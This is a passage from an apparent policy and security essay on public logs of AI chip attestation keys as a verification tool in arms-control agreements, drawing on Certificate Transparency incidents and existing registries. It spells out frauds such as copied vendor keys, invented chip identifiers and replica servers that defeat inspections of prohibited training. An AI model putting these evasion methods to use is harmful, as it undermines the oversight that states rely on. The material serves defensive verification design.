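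Intel's multi-processor servers would complicate the comparison. Such a server can delete its shared keys, then create and register a new identity (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025, *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*). The certificate shows the server's current identity but does not list the processors inside, so a reader could mistake one re-registered server for two. Two states using this design would need the certificate to list the processors and Intel to retire the old certificate.

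### Frauds that leave no entry

Suppose the vendor keeps a copy of every chip's private key and gives B the copies for 5,000 chips that B owns. B loads the copies onto ordinary servers, which answer A's nonces while the real chips carry out prohibited training elsewhere and never need to sign anything. The log contains one true certificate for each chip. The total is right, no identifier appears twice, and the factory records match the log because all 5,000 chips exist. A government could order this fraud without needing the vendor's staff to falsify a record.

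A key that B extracts from its own chip would work the same way, without the vendor's help. Asad and colleagues report that researchers have extracted attestation keys from server processors. AMD also assumes in its design that whoever houses a machine will not carry out invasive physical attacks on it. A cloud customer may accept that assumption, but in an arms-control agreement B houses the chips and has the most to gain from attacking them.

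Extraction is harder to scale if every chip has its own key, since B would have to succeed 5,000 times. If chips share a key, one extraction is enough for all of them. Barnes and Willden (2019), in *Trust but verify attestation with revocation*, explain that phone makers must install a "batch attestation key" from Google on each device they produce with Android 8.0 or later. They list accidental disclosure, mishandling and suspected extraction among the reasons for revoking such a key. Because the key passes from Google through a phone factory, it can leak without anyone opening a phone.

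Finally, the vendor could certify a genuine chip that has a hidden flaw. Its key might not strictly be rogue, because it might never leave the chip. But the chip could sign a false report when it receives a secret command. Or the vendor could be able to predict the output of the chip's random number generator, and so effectively have a copy of the key. The chip's certificate and public key would look like any others, so only an examination of the chip or its design could reveal the flaw.

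Once a log exists, a cheat who can choose among these frauds would avoid issuing rogue keys. The log would still restrain a thief who has stolen a signing key but no chip keys. How much it restrains the vendor depends on whether the vendor can obtain copies of chip keys.

### What Intel and AMD must hold

In Intel's single-processor machines, each processor has a Provisioning Root Key in its fuses, according to Johnson and colleagues, all Intel engineers. Intel stores a copy, derives the PCK from it and issues the certificate, so Intel can compute the same private key as the processor. *SinClave* (2023), a paper on SGX attestation, adds that Intel generates the root key at a key generation facility.

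Each Intel processor also has a Root Seal Key, which protects data that users' programs store on the machine. Intel treats this key differently, stating that it removes all traces of the key from its systems after burning it into the processor. *SinClave* describes the processor as generating the key, whereas Intel's wording implies that its systems hold the key for a time. Outsiders have no obvious way to confirm the deletion. Even so, Intel evidently sees a reason not to keep this key, and a state in an arms-control agreement would want the same treatment for the key that proves a chip's identity.

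On servers with several processors, the processors generate the shared keys randomly, often after the server has reached its owner. The server then encrypts these keys and sends them to Intel's registration service, which uses them to derive and certify the PCKs. According to Intel, the service stores the keys if the owner registers the server first, and discards them after use if the owner requests certificates directly. Each certificate has a "Cached Keys" flag that records whether the service stored the keys. A could refuse certificates that have the flag set to true, but it would have to trust Intel that "false" means the keys were deleted.

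AMD's specification does not state what its service holds, but it is probably a secret from which the service can compute each chip's keys. AMD says that customers may request certificates for any firmware version in the legal range. On two earlier generations, three firmware components can have any version from 0 to 127 and a fourth any version from 0 to 255, which makes 128 × 128 × 128 × 256, or about 537 million, possible keys for each chip. At 96 bytes each, a table of the public halves would take up more than 50 gigabytes per chip. However, the specification also lists an error for versions above the latest one. If the service supports far fewer versions than the legal range allows, a table would be practical.

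For the keys that belong to cloud companies, Asad and colleagues say plainly that AMD maintains the seeds.

| Design | Where the secret originates | What the vendor holds when it issues the certificate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intel, one processor | Intel's key generation facility | A copy of the secret |
| Intel, several processors, owner registers first | The server | A stored copy |
| Intel, several processors, owner requests certificates directly | The server | A copy that Intel says it discards |
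| AMD chip key | Secrets in the chip's fuses | Probably a secret that yields the key |
| AMD cloud-company key | A seed at AMD | The seed |

None of this is evidence that either company has misused a copy. The designs serve an ordinary commercial purpose by letting the vendor certify a new key after a firmware update without contacting the chip.

### Generating the key inside the chip

A vendor needs only the public half of a key to certify it, so the chip could generate the private half itself and export the public half over a protected connection at the factory. The vendor would then have no copy of the private half, and would lose its easiest way to impersonate the chip undetected. It would instead have to certify a different key, which would leave an entry in the log, or build a hidden flaw into the chip.

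To log new certificates before a firmware update, a vendor has to know the chips' future public keys. If it knows them only because it holds the chips' secrets, logging in advance conflicts with protecting against copies of those secrets.

A vendor could avoid the conflict by having each chip compute its future public keys at the factory. If all the firmware shared a single version number, 200 future keys per chip, at 96 bytes each, would take up about 19 kilobytes. For a million chips, the vendor would store about 19 gigabytes of public information and no secrets.

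Hardware can generate identity keys after delivery, as Intel's multi-processor servers do. Inspectors from state A could watch state B's chips do this. To guard against a predictable random number generator, A and B could each enter a secret random string for the chip to mix into its key. The vendor and one state together could then not reconstruct the key. This only works if the chip uses both strings, so inspectors would still have to examine the design.

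### Logging every use of a key

A log can also record what a key signs. Yu and Ryan, in *Device attacker models*, propose this for devices that malware infects from time to time. In their scheme, Bob has a long-term signing key. At regular intervals he generates a short-lived encryption key, certifies it with the long-term key and puts the certificate in a log. Alice sends him a message only after finding the certificate there. Bob compares the log with his own record of the certificates he has made. A thief who uses Bob's long-term key has to add an entry to the log, which Bob will not find in his record.

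If malware controls Bob's device for a period and each short-lived key lasts a day, the attacker can use the stolen keys for at most a day beyond that period. To read messages from any other time, the attacker would need a new certificate, which Bob could detect.

Yu and Ryan also apply the idea to systems in which a central provider can compute every client's signing key. The clients can't stop the provider from signing in their names, but they can detect it if every signature has to be in a log. A chip vendor with copies of its chips' keys is in the same position.

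Suppose A's government makes the vendor use a copied key to forge a report that one of B's chips has run a prohibited training job. If every report had to be in a log, B would notice a report that its chip never made. But B could also disown a genuine report by claiming it was forged. To settle such disputes, the chip could number its reports and include the hash of the previous report in each one. If two different reports followed the same predecessor, they would have to come from different signers.

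The method fails when B, the owner who is supposed to complain, is the one cheating. In the fraud with 5,000 copied keys, only the copies ever sign, so the log would contain one orderly sequence of reports for each chip, even though they all came from ordinary servers.

If a million chips each sent one report an hour, the log would also gain 8.76 billion entries a year. These would take up nearly nine terabytes at about a kilobyte per report, the size that Asad and colleagues give for AMD's. Yu and Ryan suggest recording one hash for a sequence of short-lived keys. A chip could publish one hash a day for its 24 hourly keys, which would cut the total to 365 million entries a year and add at most five hashes to each proof. Every chip would then need to remember its place in the sequence. Möller wrote a prototype that stores a log's latest state in the flash memory of a small USB security device,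 and estimated that the memory would last for almost 200 million updates. He concedes that an attacker who can physically back up and restore that memory could return the device to an earlier state; B could attempt the same with its own chips.

### A device that signs only logged data

Some verifiers will never check a log, because a small inspection tool may be too slow or a standard may leave no room for an inclusion proof. The restriction can instead apply to the signer.

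Companies commonly keep their signing keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs messages without revealing its private key. Möller (2026) points out in *TKey sign-if-logged pre-release* that this prevents theft of the key but not its misuse, because an intruder who controls the attached computer can make the module sign anything. Möller presents a tool from Glasklar Teknik that signs a file only after checking a proof that the file is already in a Sigsum log. The tool runs on the TKey, an open-source USB security device from Tillitis.

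A chip vendor could use such a device as follows:

1. The vendor prepares a chip certificate, signs it with an ordinary "submit key" and sends the signature to the log.
2. The log returns a proof of logging.
3. The vendor passes the certificate's hash and the proof to the device.
4. The device checks the proof, including the signatures of the required witnesses, and then signs the certificate with its internal key.

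The finished certificate looks like any other, so a verifier without log support can accept it. But nobody can get the signature without first creating a log entry.

The device enforces this through the way it derives its key. At startup, its firmware hashes together a secret unique to the device, the program it is about to run, and an optional password. The program uses the result to derive a signing key from its settings:

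program secret = H(device secret, program, password)

signing key = derived from HMAC(program secret, signature type, submit keys, log policy)

HMAC is a hash computed with a secret key, and the log policy lists the accepted logs and witnesses. If an intruder installs a program without the log check, or adds a fake log to the policy, the device produces a different signing key. Verifiers won't recognize signatures made with it.

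This could make rogue issuance visible even when verifiers skip the check. It would not help with copied or extracted chip keys, because a server holding a copy has no such device to restrain it. The scheme also has costs for the vendor:

- **Time.** Checking a proof takes 20 seconds or more. One device would need about 230 days to sign a million certificates. If the vendor used a format in which one signature covers a batch of 50,000 chips, it would need only 20 signatures, or about seven minutes.
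- **Replacement.** Every device has a different key, so a broken one cannot be replaced without setting up a new signing authority. Changing the accepted logs, witnesses or submit keys has the same effect. Möller advises creating spare submit keys in advance.
- **Compatibility.** The tool supports two types of signature, Ed25519 and ECDSA on the P-256 curve. Intel's SGX authorities already use the latter. AMD's use RSA, which the tool does not support.
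- **Readability.** A Sigsum log contains a hash of each file rather than the file itself. A reader could count the vendor's signatures, but the vendor would have to publish the certificates separately before anyone could search them for false chip identifiers.

A larger problem is that the vendor cannot yet prove that its signing key is in such a device. Möller wants future TKey hardware to make this possible. Even then, A would have to trust whoever certified the TKey and whoever put the secret into it, as it does with AI chips. Still, inspectors from both states could examine a handful of signing devices and watch the setup far more easily than they could inspect a million chips. They would also have to restrict the vendor's root key, because it could otherwise certify an ordinary signing key outside the device. Alternatively, A and B could trust the device's key directly and ignore the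 root.

### Why revocations must be in the log

Once someone has found a rogue key, verifiers need to stop accepting it. Google publishes a list for this purpose at a single web address, as Barnes and Willden describe. It contains every Android attestation key that Google has permanently revoked or temporarily suspended, with a reason such as a compromised key or a software flaw. A reader can tell from the encrypted connection that the list comes from Google, but not whether other readers got the same list or what it contained last month.

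In an agreement between rivals A and B, a vendor could exploit that gap by leaving a stolen key out of the revocation list it sends to A, so that A keeps accepting false reports. It could also tell A that it has revoked the keys of 10,000 genuine chips in B's data centres. A would then reject those chips' reports and perhaps accuse B of cheating, while B's copy of the list would not show the keys as revoked.

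The date of a revocation can matter as much as its content. Suppose a report on 3 March shows prohibited training on one of B's chips. A week later the vendor revokes the chip's key, claims it did so on 1 March, and tells A to disregard the report. If the revocation is in the log and A saved a checkpoint on 3 March, A can show that the revocation was logged after that. Whether someone had stolen the key would remain in dispute.

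Logging revocations would add only 365 entries a year if the vendor kept its revoked certificates in a sorted tree and added the tree's root hash to the main log once a day. A would then accept a revocation list only if its root was in the log and no more than, say, two days old, because otherwise B could supply an outdated list. Yu and Ryan describe a related "proof of currency", which shows that a certificate is the latest valid one for its owner. In a log with one owner, that certificate is always the last entry, so the proof is an ordinary inclusion proof whose path turns right at every level of the tree. A log for a million chips would need a more elaborate structure, sorted by owner.

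Revoking a rogue certificate for a chip that doesn't exist harms no honest user. Revoking a copied or extracted key also disables the genuine chip, and revoking a shared key disables every machine that uses it. Under AMD's design, installing new firmware gives the chip a new key, so the chip can recover if the thief has only the key for one firmware version. If the thief or the vendor has the underlying secret, the new keys are exposed too. Replacing 5,000 such chips at $30,000 each would cost $150 million.

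## Telling a false entry from a true one

Google could have spotted DigiNotar's false certificate in a log because it knew which certificates it had ordered. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) calls such knowledge ground truth. The owner of a website name shares it with a monitor, which compares it with each new certificate for that name. Without it, the monitor cannot tell whether an entry is false.

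A chip's serial number has no owner who can be relied on to spot a false entry. State A can't judge a chip's identifier and public key by reading them in the log, because both look like random numbers and A has no order of its own to check them against. The vendor knows whether it made the chip, and state B knows whether it received it. But in the fraud with 5,000 imaginary chips, B benefits from the false entries and the vendor may have forged them.

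A monitor can catch careless forgeries without already knowing which entries are true. The Certificate Transparency project's guide suggests looking for certificates with unusual permissions, such as the power to certify other keys. This test would also be useful for chips, because the holder of such a certificate could create further keys that never enter the log. It would miss a competent forger, who would copy the format of an ordinary chip certificate.

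### Symantec and Fina

The web's record is mixed, even though domain owners can recognize false certificates. On 14 September 2015, a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec issued a precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Chrome had required logging for this class of certificate since January. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015), published four days after the precertificate was issued, reports that Google found the entry in the logs. Symantec attributed the precertificate to an internal test.

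Symantec then reported 23 test certificates that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) says that Google found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work". Symantec investigated again and on 12 October announced another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Mozilla dates the practice back to April 2009, more than six years earlier.

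The 2,458 certificates were for domains that nobody owned, so no domain owner could have complained about them. They are the closest the web has come to log entries for chips that don't exist. A reader could have looked up whether each domain existed, but doing the same for chips would require an inventory checked by someone other than the vendor.

Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes a case in which discovery took much longer. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that translates website names into numerical addresses. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. The first public notice was a forum post on 1 September 2025, 561 days after the first certificate. Fina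 had revoked most of the twelve by then, some within minutes, but Zhang's *Incident Report* (2025) identified three that were still valid on 3 September.

Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice, because it operates a log and runs a monitor that warns its customers about false certificates. However, the monitor did not send alerts for certificates that named a numerical address. Cloudflare had not enabled alerts for all its own domains because they were so noisy, and it had too many names and certificates for its staff to keep up with manual reviews. Its staff then misjudged two private reports before noticing one on a public mailing list.

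Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most programs that use a service like 1.1.1.1 do not, so those programs would have accepted the certificates even if Fina had left them out of the logs.

### How much do monitors miss?

Few website owners read the logs themselves. In 2018, the smallest set of logs that would cover nearly all the certificates Chrome accepted was growing by about 28 gigabytes a day. Owners instead ask a monitoring service which certificates exist for their names. In October 2018, Li, Lin and colleagues searched five of these services for certificates for the 1,000 most popular websites (*The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency*, 2021). They had no complete list of certificates, so they compared each service's results with the pooled results of all five. Each service missed between 12.6% and 52.3% of the pooled certificates.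 On less popular sites, the best service missed 1% or less and the worst missed between 6.7% and 22.2%.

These figures are disputed. In *Reliability of Monitors*, Kimura (2023) asked on a mailing list what anyone was doing about the problem, and Andrew Ayer replied that he saw no credible evidence of a serious one. Ayer founded SSLMate, one of the five services, for which Li and colleagues report a gap of 47.1%. He wrote that they had read only the first page of multi-page answers, and had counted precertificates as missing when his service had deliberately returned the finished certificate instead. When he corresponded with one of them in 2019, that researcher could not name a single certificate that met the browsers' logging rules and was missing from his service. Ayer has a commercial interest, but one such certificate would have settled the dispute, so the figure for SSLMate at least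 looks unreliable.

*Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024), from a group that overlaps with Li's, compared six monitors over 52 days in early 2020 and identified 14 potential faults. One service, Entrust Search, treated capital and small letters as different. A forger could have obtained a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm", and a search for the usual spelling would have missed it.

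Volume is a much smaller problem for chips, because a state can download the whole log and search it with its own software. But a forger could still exploit a fault like Entrust's. If A's program treats the identifiers "00A7" and "a7" as different, it will fail to detect that two certificates are for the same chip. The log's operator should therefore accept only one way of writing each identifier.

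### When a thief has the signing key

The web's method does carry over to chips when the vendor is honest and someone else has stolen its signing key. The vendor can then monitor the log as a domain owner would. Each night it downloads the new entries and checks every certificate against its own record of what it meant to sign, and any certificate missing from that record is false.

The vendor has to compare whole certificates, because a thief could reuse a real chip's identifier and change only the key. It also needs to keep its production record away from the computers that sign certificates, so that an intruder who breaks into those computers, as happened at DigiNotar, cannot also alter the record. For example, the factory's test equipment could send each chip's public key to a separate database.

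This check depends on the vendor's willingness to report a mismatch. If a government has ordered the false certificates, it can also order the vendor's staff to ignore the mismatch. A could make silence riskier for the vendor by requiring it to sign a statement each day that it has checked every entry up to a given log size. The vendor could not then easily blame a thief a year later for an entry it had already vouched for.

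### Duplicates and closed batches

When the vendor is the suspect, A has to look for entries that contradict each other or contradict something outside the log. Sorting the entries by chip identifier exposes any chip listed with two different keys, but a forger can avoid this by inventing an identifier that no chip has.

The vendor could make this harder by closing each batch. Suppose it makes the million chips in 20 batches of 50,000. After a batch passes its final tests, the vendor adds a closing entry to the log with the batch number, the number of chips and a full list of their identifiers. From then on, any certificate for that batch with an unlisted identifier must be false. The vendor can still issue new certificates to existing chips after a firmware update, because the list contains only identifiers.

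Closing a batch limits when someone can commit the fraud. A thief who steals the signing key in 2028 cannot add an imaginary chip to a batch that the vendor closed in 2027. A government that starts pressuring the vendor after the chips are sold cannot do so either. Both would have to open a new batch, and A could ask which factory made it.

A vendor can put 5,000 invented identifiers on the list before closing it. Listing all the real chips as well would make the total 5,000 too high, so the vendor can leave out the 5,000 real chips that B intends to hide. Those chips don't need certificates because they will never have to prove their identity to A. The number of entries will then equal the number of chips made, so comparing the totals won't reveal the false entries.

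### Counting wafers and following shipments

A declared total is useful only if someone can compare it with an independent count. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying rules on AI training, suggests that monitoring production lines at advanced chip factories may be a relatively straightforward way to find out how many such chips exist.

Counting silicon wafers, the discs on which factories make chips, would be too imprecise for this purpose. Suppose each wafer has room for 60 chips and 70% of them work. A million working chips would then need about 23,800 wafers. If the inspectors misjudged the working share by one percentage point, their total would be wrong by about 14,300 chips, nearly three times the size of B's fraud.

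Inspectors could get an exact number by counting finished chips as they leave the final test. If they also read the chips' identifiers and compared them with the closing list, they would find any identifiers the vendor had invented and any real chips it had left out. They would be supplying the ground truth that a domain owner supplies on the web. However, the vendor would have to reveal its production figures, and the check would not cover chips made before the inspectors arrived.

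After the chips leave the factory, the two states could track them from owner to owner. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip. If a chip goes missing, the last recorded holder is held responsible. ChinaTalk's *how to enforce the chip ban* proposes a similar scheme for American export controls. Sellers would register each sale under the chip's unique identifier and report any chips that were resold, lost or destroyed. Officials would then check at random that the registered owner still had the chip.

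In a chip log, each buyer could sign a receipt for every chip it received, and the vendor would remain responsible for unclaimed chips. This would protect an honest buyer. If A's government made the vendor invent chips in B's name, B would refuse to sign for them. B would sign for fake chips that served its own fraud, but it would then have promised to present 5,000 chips that do not exist.

### Inspecting a chip that cannot call for help

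A can test that promise by asking to see the chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes inspections in which the inspectors name a random sample of chips by their identifiers and the data centre's operator must provide access to them. It recommends short notice and random timing to make cover-ups harder.

A visual count would not be enough. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, a briefing from a British research institute, reports that companies can pass an export-control inspection by displaying non-functional replica servers while the real chips are elsewhere. Nor would it be enough for the machine on display to answer a nonce, because a replica could forward the nonce to an ordinary server that holds the rogue key. The inspectors have to prevent any other machine from answering:

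1. A and B jointly generate a random number, which selects entries from the log.
2. B has a few hours to present the chip for each selected entry.
3. The inspectors put the chip's circuit board in a shielded box, with no network connection and with a power supply and host computer that both states have examined.
4. The host computer sends a nonce, and the inspectors check the signed reply against the public key in the log entry.
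5. The chip runs a demanding calculation, and the inspectors compare its speed and power consumption with those of a known genuine chip.

The last step is needed because a cheap processor hidden on the board could hold the rogue key and sign the reply. B could go further and fit such a processor next to a genuine AI chip, so the inspectors should also examine the board for extra parts, perhaps with X-rays. B would struggle to prepare this trick in a few hours, since it would not know in advance which of its keys the inspectors would choose.

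Copied keys leave no false entry in the log, but the same procedure could expose them, because B would have to bring the genuine chip back from its secret work before the deadline.

Inspections on this scale would be expensive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests having the owner send selected chips to the inspectors instead. The authorities could lend out spare chips to reduce the disruption, but would need secure storage and trained staff. IAPS also considers inspection by live video, which costs less but is easier to fake, for instance with an AI-generated picture. Video would be particularly weak here because the inspectors could not isolate the chip.

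### How many chips to inspect

Suppose the log has *N* entries, *K* of which are false, and the inspectors choose *n* entries at random. Each false entry escapes the sample with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. The chance that all of them escape is therefore roughly:

(1 − *n*/*N*)^*K*

If 1,000 of a million entries are false and inspectors test a random sample of 3,000 chips, the chance that the sample contains no false entries is 0.997^1,000, or about 5%. The inspectors therefore have a 95% chance of choosing at least one. If only one entry were false, they would need to test 950,000 chips for the same chance.

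| False entries in a log of one million | Chips to test for a 95% chance of finding one |
| --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 29,500 |
| 10 | 259,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 |

Inspectors would probably need only 600 inspections to find B's fraud with 5,000 rogue keys. If the fraud has to continue, they can also improve their chances by sampling repeatedly. A single sample of 3,000 has only a 26% chance of including at least one of 100 false entries, but drawing a new sample of that size every month would raise the chance to 97% over a year.

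These figures hold only if the inspectors always recognize a false entry when they test it and draw their sample from the whole log. If B could exclude a military site from inspection, it would assign all its imaginary chips to that site.

### Lost and broken chips

The usual sign of a false entry is that B cannot produce the chip, but chips also break, and honest owners lose them. Suppose 2% of the million chips, or 20,000, break or disappear in a year. A sample of 3,000 would include about 60 of them, give or take about eight by chance. If there were also 1,000 false entries, the sample would include about three more missing chips, too few for inspectors to distinguish from normal variation. Even if they knew the ordinary rate of loss exactly, they would need to test more than 70,000 chips before the excess stood out clearly.

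Smuggling makes the ordinary rate hard to know. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025), an announcement from the American think tank CNAS, summarizes Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist's estimate that smugglers may have taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Those chips are real, but their official owners couldn't show them to an inspector, just as B couldn't show an imaginary chip.

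The two states could reduce this problem by requiring B to report losses and breakages every week, before it knows which chips the inspectors will choose. The vendor would immediately revoke the certificate of each reported chip. B could still report an imaginary chip as broken, but it could no longer use that rogue key. A chip that B had not reported and could not produce would be suspicious. At a loss rate of 2% a year, a sample of 3,000 would include only about one chip that had really been lost or broken since the last report, compared with three false entries.

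However, B could then report 5,000 genuine chips as broken and move them to a secret site, without needing any rogue keys. B should therefore have to hand over the remains of broken chips, and A should limit how many chips B can lose completely. B could use that whole allowance to cheat, so the limit would have to be much smaller than the number of chips needed for a prohibited training run. B should also not be able to avoid an inspection by refusing access. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can define refusing to cooperate as a violation in itself.

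### One false account or one stolen secret

Sampling is useful in these examples because the two states are counting chips. If each chip reports on its own activity, a rogue key falsifies the report of one chip in a million, so B gains little until it has thousands of rogue keys. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues similarly that random audits would probably find evidence of smuggling without anyone checking every chip, because frontier training takes a lot of chips.

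When chips guard a secret, a single false entry can be enough to expose it. Suppose A allows B's experts to test one of A's AI models. A encrypts the model and releases the decryption key to any chip that can prove it is genuine, because genuine chips are designed to run the model without letting anyone copy it. If the log includes just one rogue key held by B, B can load that key onto an ordinary server, obtain the decryption key and copy the whole model. A sample of 3,000 would have a 0.3% chance of including that false entry, and finding it later would not undo the theft.

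The web faces this second kind of harm too, since DigiNotar's intruder needed only one false certificate to impersonate Google's sites. Web logs can expose such a certificate only because Google can check every logged certificate for its own names.

A should therefore not give a secret to any chip whose only credential is a valid entry in the log. It could choose 2,000 chips for the tests, have inspectors examine all of them, and release the decryption key only to those chips' public keys. If that is impractical, A could wait until a certificate has been in the log for a month. This gives an honest vendor time to disown a thief's forgery, but it wouldn't help if the vendor forged the certificate.

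### The value of a signed certificate

A false entry carries the vendor's signature, so A can show it to anyone. Treitz explains that on the web, the signature lets an auditor identify the responsible authority. Root authorities have to use a public database to list the authorities they have approved. The auditor blames the signer if it is listed, and otherwise blames the root authority that secretly approved it. A chip vendor could publish a similar list of its signing keys.

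The signature proves that someone used the vendor's key, but it doesn't show who used it or whether the certificate is false. If the log contains two keys for one chip, or adds an identifier that wasn't listed in a closed batch, any third country can verify the contradiction from the log alone. But if B fails to produce a chip, a third country has to rely on the inspectors, so staff from both states should sign the record of each inspection. B's signed receipt for the missing chip would also be useful evidence.

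The culprit will probably say that it made a mistake. Symantec and Fina both described their false certificates as internal tests, and there is no evidence that either was lying. Fina also told Cloudflare that it had kept the private keys in its own controlled environment and destroyed them immediately, but Cloudflare could not verify this. A chip vendor could say the same about a rogue key while B was using it.

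The two states could agree in advance that such an excuse does not matter. The vendor would have to sign its test certificates with a separate key that no verifier trusts. Any test certificate signed with the real key would then be a breach, whatever the intention. Accidents would still happen, so the penalty for a single one should be mild. An accident would be a poor explanation for 5,000 false entries, each of which B had claimed with a signed receipt.

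Google's response to Symantec is a useful model for dealing with a vendor that may only have been careless. Sleevi announced that Symantec would have to support logging for all its new certificates from June 2016. Google also asked Symantec to explain why its own search had missed certificates that outsiders found in minutes. It expected an independent auditor to check, among other things, whether Symantec's employees could have obtained certificates for keys they controlled.

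Verifiers can act faster than the company at fault. Cloudflare alerted both Fina and Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina by default, at 12:16 on 3 September 2025. About nine hours later, Microsoft reported that it was blocking the certificates Cloudflare had identified. Fina took about eighteen hours to revoke them all. A would do better to block a rogue certificate in its own verifiers than to wait for the vendor to revoke it.

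Browser makers could stop trusting DigiNotar completely because websites could buy certificates elsewhere. A and B cannot stop trusting their only vendor without losing the use of a million chips. But A could choose a checkpoint from before the fraud, continue to accept the certificates already logged by then, and reject anything newer until it was satisfied with the vendor's explanation. It could also use the false entries to guide other investigations, such as the staff interviews and intelligence work that Baker and colleagues include among their six layers of verification.

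## Hardware registries already in use

No chip vendor appears to publish a log of every AI chip it makes. The closest systems in use cover either one company's USB devices or the servers behind one service. Their designers built them for ordinary customers rather than rival states, and outsiders can't always read the records.

### One log entry per TKey

Tillitis, the maker of the TKey, lets owners check that a device still has the identity it had when it left the company. A different device swapped in during delivery would fail the check. Tillitis' *tkey-verification*, the software's public repository, described the process in 2024, before it involved a log. A computer at Tillitis takes each new device through these steps:

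1. It reads the device's unique identifier. One half gives the hardware revision and the other half is a random serial number.
2. It loads a small signing program onto the TKey. The device derives a key pair from this program and its own internal secret, and returns the public half.
3. It sends a random challenge and uses the public key to check the device's signature.
4. It asks the program for a hash of the firmware in the device's ROM, and compares the answer with the firmware that Tillitis expects for that revision.
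5. A separate signing server signs a statement that contains the identifier, the firmware hash and the public key.
6. Tillitis publishes the signature, along with the name and hash of the signing program.

To verify a TKey, the owner's computer repeats the first four steps with exactly the same signing program, because a different program would produce a different key. It then rebuilds the statement from the device's responses and checks Tillitis's signature on it. If the signature is valid, the identifier, firmware hash and key are the same as when Tillitis signed them.

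By December 2025, Tillitis had changed the last two steps in the software. The signing server now produces a signed request to a Sigsum log. A second program submits the request, collects the proof of logging and writes a verification file, which Tillitis publishes at a web address ending in the device's identifier. The owner's tool has the accepted signing keys and log policy built in and checks the proof before reporting that the TKey is genuine. It can also read verification files from a local folder, so an owner can check a device without telling Tillitis which one it is.

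It is unclear how many TKeys have a log entry. In a newsletter, Tillitis (2025) said it was adding Sigsum support for Castor, the next version of the TKey platform. Tillitis still listed Castor as an alpha release in May 2026, with one version under audit.

The tool also still accepts signatures from older Tillitis keys, so that existing owners can check their devices. In the 2024 design, the signed statement contained no date, so someone who gained control of an old signing key could sign a statement for a counterfeit TKey today, and the tool would presumably accept it without a log entry. Tillitis could prevent this by logging all the old statements in bulk and then removing the old keys from the tool.

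### What a stranger can learn from the TKey log

Anyone can search a Sigsum log for entries signed with Tillitis's key. Sigsum says the aim is to make a signer's use of its key transparent. But each entry contains only a 32-byte checksum of the signed data, a 32-byte hash of the signer's public key and a 64-byte signature, so from the log alone people can count Tillitis's statements but can't tell which TKeys they describe.

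In 2024, the published verification files contained the vendor's signature, the time, and the name and hash of the signing program, but not the device's public key. If the newer files also leave out the public key, only someone who has the TKey can rebuild the statement and match it to a checksum in the log.

Tillitis could compare the log with its production record. If an intruder used its signing server to approve 50 counterfeit TKeys, the company would find 50 extra entries in the log. A buyer of one of the counterfeits would still see a message that the TKey was genuine.

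A copied device secret would leave no extra entry. According to Tillitis's instructions, verifying a TKey shows that a program running on it has the same identity as before and, "to a lesser degree", that the firmware is the same, but does not prove that nobody has tampered with the device. The firmware claim is presumably qualified because the device itself reports its firmware hash.

A vendor of AI chips could copy the procedure, but it should log the whole statement instead of a checksum, so that states A and B can search for any identifier listed with two keys. For a million chips, checksum entries would take 128 megabytes instead of two gigabytes, but neither state needs to save that space.

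### Apple's certificate ceremony

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. The user's device encrypts each request to a particular server's key. A single rogue key could expose users' private data, just as one could expose the AI model that state A shares with state B's experts in the earlier example. Apple can't rely on finding one false certificate among thousands afterwards, so it focuses mostly on controlling how certificates are issued.

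Apple keeps the certificate authority for its own servers offline and issues certificates in supervised ceremonies that can cover thousands of servers at a time. Members of three Apple teams must take part. A software toolkit does most of the work, after a check that the participants are using an approved version. Each server must pass five checks before it receives a certificate. The accounting firm EY examined this process for the year to 30 April 2026.

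The process must establish that the server contains authentic Apple silicon, that it arrived unchanged from the factory, and that Apple can account for its custody throughout. The toolkit also compares the server's measurements with the approved values in Apple's public software log. Another control checks for certificates that the signing hardware issued outside a ceremony.

This last control is a private version of the comparison Tillitis could make with its log. It could catch an insider who used the signing hardware alone. It would be less useful against a thief with a copy of the key, who could sign certificates on another machine without leaving a trace in Apple's hardware. It also probably would not stop three teams all following the same government order, because they would sign the false certificates in a properly attended ceremony.

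The toolkit can repeat one check for one server and print the underlying queries for an auditor to run by hand. EY concluded that Apple's controls were effective. An earlier report from Apple (2025), covering the year to 31 July 2025, describes essentially the same process. The two audit periods overlap by three months, so there is no gap between them.

A yearly audit is quite different from a log. Apple commissioned the audit, and EY's report gives an opinion on the controls rather than a list of certificates. The report also does not cover the physical security that three outside companies provide at some of the data centres. In *Mind the Gap*, a short paper on the limits of attestation, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) note that Apple's approach does not allow independent verification by third parties. A rival state would therefore have to trust Apple and its auditor.

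The ceremony would adapt well to an agreement between rivals. The quorum could consist of the vendor, state A and state B instead of three teams from one company. Each state would bring its own copy of the toolkit and its own list of inspected chips. Before each session, the inspectors would compare the number of signatures the signing hardware had made with the number of certificates in the log. A government that controlled only the vendor could then not use that hardware in secret, although the states would still have to rule out copies of the key.

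### Apple's ledger of Google's hardware

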